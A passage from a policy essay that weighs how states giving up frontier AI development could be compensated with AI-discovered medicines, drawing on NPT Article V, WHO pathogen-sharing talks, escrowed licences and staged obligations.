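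COVID-19 was an unusually favorable case. The disease was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers had results within months, and governments had paid for production in advance. A trial of a tuberculosis drug has to treat patients for months, then follow them for perhaps another year to see whether the disease returns. A stronger drug could be tested on fewer patients, but the trial would take almost as long.

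The second half of his estimate concerns delivery. Cockburn and colleagues found that most new drugs had still not launched in low-income countries after ten years. Amodei says he is less confident about inequality than about invention, but he hopes for single-dose vaccines, which would be easier to deliver. The lenacapavir generic came much faster because donors paid for it and planned ahead. Getting half of AI's benefits to Malawi within ten years therefore looks possible for a handful of medicines that donors want. For medicines in general, it would require a much better Phase II success rate than AI has shown so far and far more money for delivery.

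### What a reward in ten years is worth

Suppose a developer state promises the rights to 20 candidates, each with a one-in-ten chance of approval. That chance is a reasonable guess, a little above BIO's 8 per cent and below the 18 per cent that results from combining Jayatunga's rates for the first two phases with the usual rates for later stages. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 to the 20th power, or 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent.

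That calculation assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently. If one AI model chose all 20 targets, a mistake in its understanding of biology could make them all fail. Suppose there is an even chance that the model's approach is sound, and that each candidate has a one-in-five chance of success if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each candidate still has a one-in-ten chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 49 per cent. Malawi would also care which drug succeeded. If only two of the 20 were for tuberculosis, the chance of getting a tuberculosis drug would be 19 per cent, even if the candidates were independent.

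A benefit is also worth less the later it arrives. If a state discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a drug that will be worth $100 million when it arrives in ten years is worth about $61 million today ($100 million divided by 1.05 to the power of ten). The 12 per cent chance that no drug arrives cuts this to $54 million. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the agreement collapses, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, which reduces the value of the promise to $32 million.

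Because the costs begin before the reward arrives, a state that gave up $10 million a year for ten years would need a reward worth about $126 million in the tenth year to break even. Governments disagree about how heavily to discount future health benefits, and at 2 per cent a year the $100 million drug would be worth $82 million today. But a finance minister comparing the promise with an AI industry that could start paying taxes next year is unlikely to choose the lower rate.

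### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar promise. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. A state couldn't develop such explosives without learning to make a bomb, so states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to try. In return, under the treaty, the "potential benefits" would be available to them without discrimination. The price was to be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development.

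No state ever received a nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States carried out 27 tests in its peaceful explosions programme and ended it in 1977. The gas from its test wells was radioactive, and nobody wanted to buy it. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 explosions at home for mining, gas storage and similar purposes before stopping in 1988. The treaty required its members to start negotiating the arrangements "as soon as possible" but set no deadline for finishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency studied procedures for years, but the special agreement that Article V called for was never concluded. In 1996 governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, and in 2000 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

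The technology failed on its own, so the nuclear powers didn't need to cheat anyone. States without nuclear weapons probably lost little, since there is now almost no demand for digging canals with atomic bombs. They also stayed in the treaty, which suggests that most joined mainly for security. Medicines are more likely to succeed than nuclear canals because there are many of them and some will surely work.

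Article V's drafting would still be dangerous in an AI agreement. States without nuclear weapons were bound from the day they joined, but the article offered them no substitute if the explosions proved useless. A better clause would promise benefits of a minimum value by a fixed date. If no new medicine had reached Malawi by 2040, for example, the developer state would owe Malawi an agreed sum or existing medicines worth as much. Article V's pricing rule is worth copying because it would let states that forgo frontier AI buy AI-designed drugs without paying for the research.

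### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex sets up another trade of something now for something later. A country that detected a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and the pathogen's genetic sequence. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, which WHO would distribute according to need (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and the rest of WHO's share would be sold at affordable prices.

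Developing countries have reason to want this in writing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a trial vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a framework for influenza, under which manufacturers that use WHO's flu samples sign contracts promising a share of their pandemic vaccine. No flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would honour the contracts.

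The new annex would cover other pathogens. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and met again in September. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would oversee the system. Some delegates saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September meeting asked for binding contracts with drug companies.

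The ninth round, in November, also ended without a final text. Boursorama reports progress on how to share products within a legally binding system, and negotiators still hope to finish by May 2027. Rebel News quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as telling negotiators that the real deadline "is the next pandemic".

The African Group has proposed a way for countries to secure commitments from manufacturers before sharing pathogen samples and data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes a system in which the samples and data stay under the control of the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would get access only after signing one contract with that country or region and another, on sharing products, with WHO. Critics could reasonably object that this would slow research in the first weeks of an outbreak, when speed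 matters most.

An AI agreement would face the same conflict. A state could refuse to close its frontier programme until developer states had signed contracts with drug companies, but the programme would meanwhile keep creating whatever risk the agreement was meant to prevent. Forgoing states do have one advantage over states that share a virus, because they can start training frontier AI again, whereas nobody can take back a published genetic sequence.

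### Existing medicines first

Until AI discoveries arrive, developer states could provide medicines that already exist. They could buy licences on current HIV and cancer drugs for Brazil, or pay for Malawi's supplies of lenacapavir. In the earlier example, existing medicines worth $10 million a year would cover the state's yearly loss, and any later discovery would be extra.

Early deliveries would also test the system. If the developer state couldn't get a known medicine registered, bought and shipped to Malawi within two years, the forgoing states would find out then instead of ten years later. The medicines would have to be additional to the aid a developer state already gave, or it could relabel that aid.

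AI can speed up this part of the reward by finding new uses for existing drugs, whose safety doctors already know. Early in 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill made by Eli Lilly, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. American regulators allowed its emergency use that November. A trial with more than 8,000 patients later found that it reduced deaths by about an eighth, and in 2021 Lilly licensed several Indian companies to make generic versions. Few searches will go so well, since the pandemic brought unusual money and attention. But a developer state that ran such searches for forgoing states could have results years before its first new drug.

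Norway already buys most existing medicines, so licences for those would do little for it. While it waited for new discoveries, it might prefer supervised use of the developer state's AI.

### Rights in escrow

In an escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. When the owner of a drug filed its first patent, it would sign a licence for all forgoing states and deposit it with an independent body such as the Medicines Patent Pool. As trials finished, the owner would add permission to rely on their data. The licence would take effect automatically when any major regulator approved the drug, even if the owner or its government objected. It could also take effect if the owner abandoned development, so that a non-profit could continue the work.

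As with access clauses, the best time to get a drug's owner to sign a licence is before it knows what the drug is worth. At the usual success rates, twelve of every thirteen licences on drugs entering trials would be worthless. Companies would still resist licences that cover rich countries, so the developer state would have to pay them or make the deposit a condition of public support. Companies cannot deposit licences on undiscovered drugs, so escrow protects forgoing states only after the first patent application.

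Money can cover the earlier period. A developer state might deposit $1 billion and get it back in stages as new medicines reached forgoing states. If it broke the agreement, those states would receive the remainder. The deposit would have to be held outside the developer state's control. It would also have to grow over time, because a state whose economy AI had greatly enlarged might be willing to forfeit $1 billion.

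### Staged obligations

Both sides could also commit in steps, so that neither gave up everything before seeing the other perform. A schedule might look like this:

| When | Developer state | Forgoing state |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Starts delivering existing medicines and pays the deposit | Stops frontier training and admits inspectors, but keeps its chips and staff |
| Year 2 | Has placed licences on all covered candidates in escrow | Moves its AI researchers to permitted work |
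| Year 5 | Has at least 20 candidates in trials | Sells the chips it doesn't need for permitted work |
| Year 12 | Has new medicines on sale in forgoing states, or pays the agreed sum | Continues to abstain |

If one side missed a step, the other could return to its previous step. The early milestones are things a developer state can control, such as signed licences and trials under way, because approvals alone would leave nothing to check for a decade. The forgoing state stops frontier training at the start, since a slower timetable would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

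Its threat to restart would weaken every year, though. A team that stopped in 2027 would be far behind by 2032, with old chips and its former researchers in other jobs. Staging therefore protects a forgoing state best in the first few years. Staging could also tempt governments to build up an AI programme just before the talks to have more to trade. Negotiators could discourage this by basing payments on each programme's size at a date before the talks began.

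### A developer state with nothing to fear

These remedies work only if the developer state would lose something by breaking the agreement, such as its deposit, its reputation or the restraint of other countries. Advanced AI might give that state such an overwhelming military and economic lead that it could stop delivering medicines without losing anything that mattered to it. The danger is greatest late in the agreement, when most of the new medicines are due. Other governments might foresee this and refuse a deal that would have benefited everyone.

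States that forgo frontier AI would be most secure in the benefits they already held. If a developer state had transferred the Norwegian patent on a drug to Norway, Norwegian courts would decide who could use it. A plant in Senegal whose engineers had learned to make a vaccine could keep making it. But a dominant state could still threaten countries that used these benefits and withhold all later discoveries.

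Forgoing states would be better protected if several developer states joined the agreement, provided that none pulled far ahead of the rest. A share in controlling the AI systems themselves would protect them more, but developer states would be much more reluctant to grant that than a licence on a drug. Some forgoing states also have bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and a developer state would hesitate to break a promise to the Dutch while it still needed those machines. Malawi has no comparable bargaining power, so it would have the most reason to insist on early deliveries.
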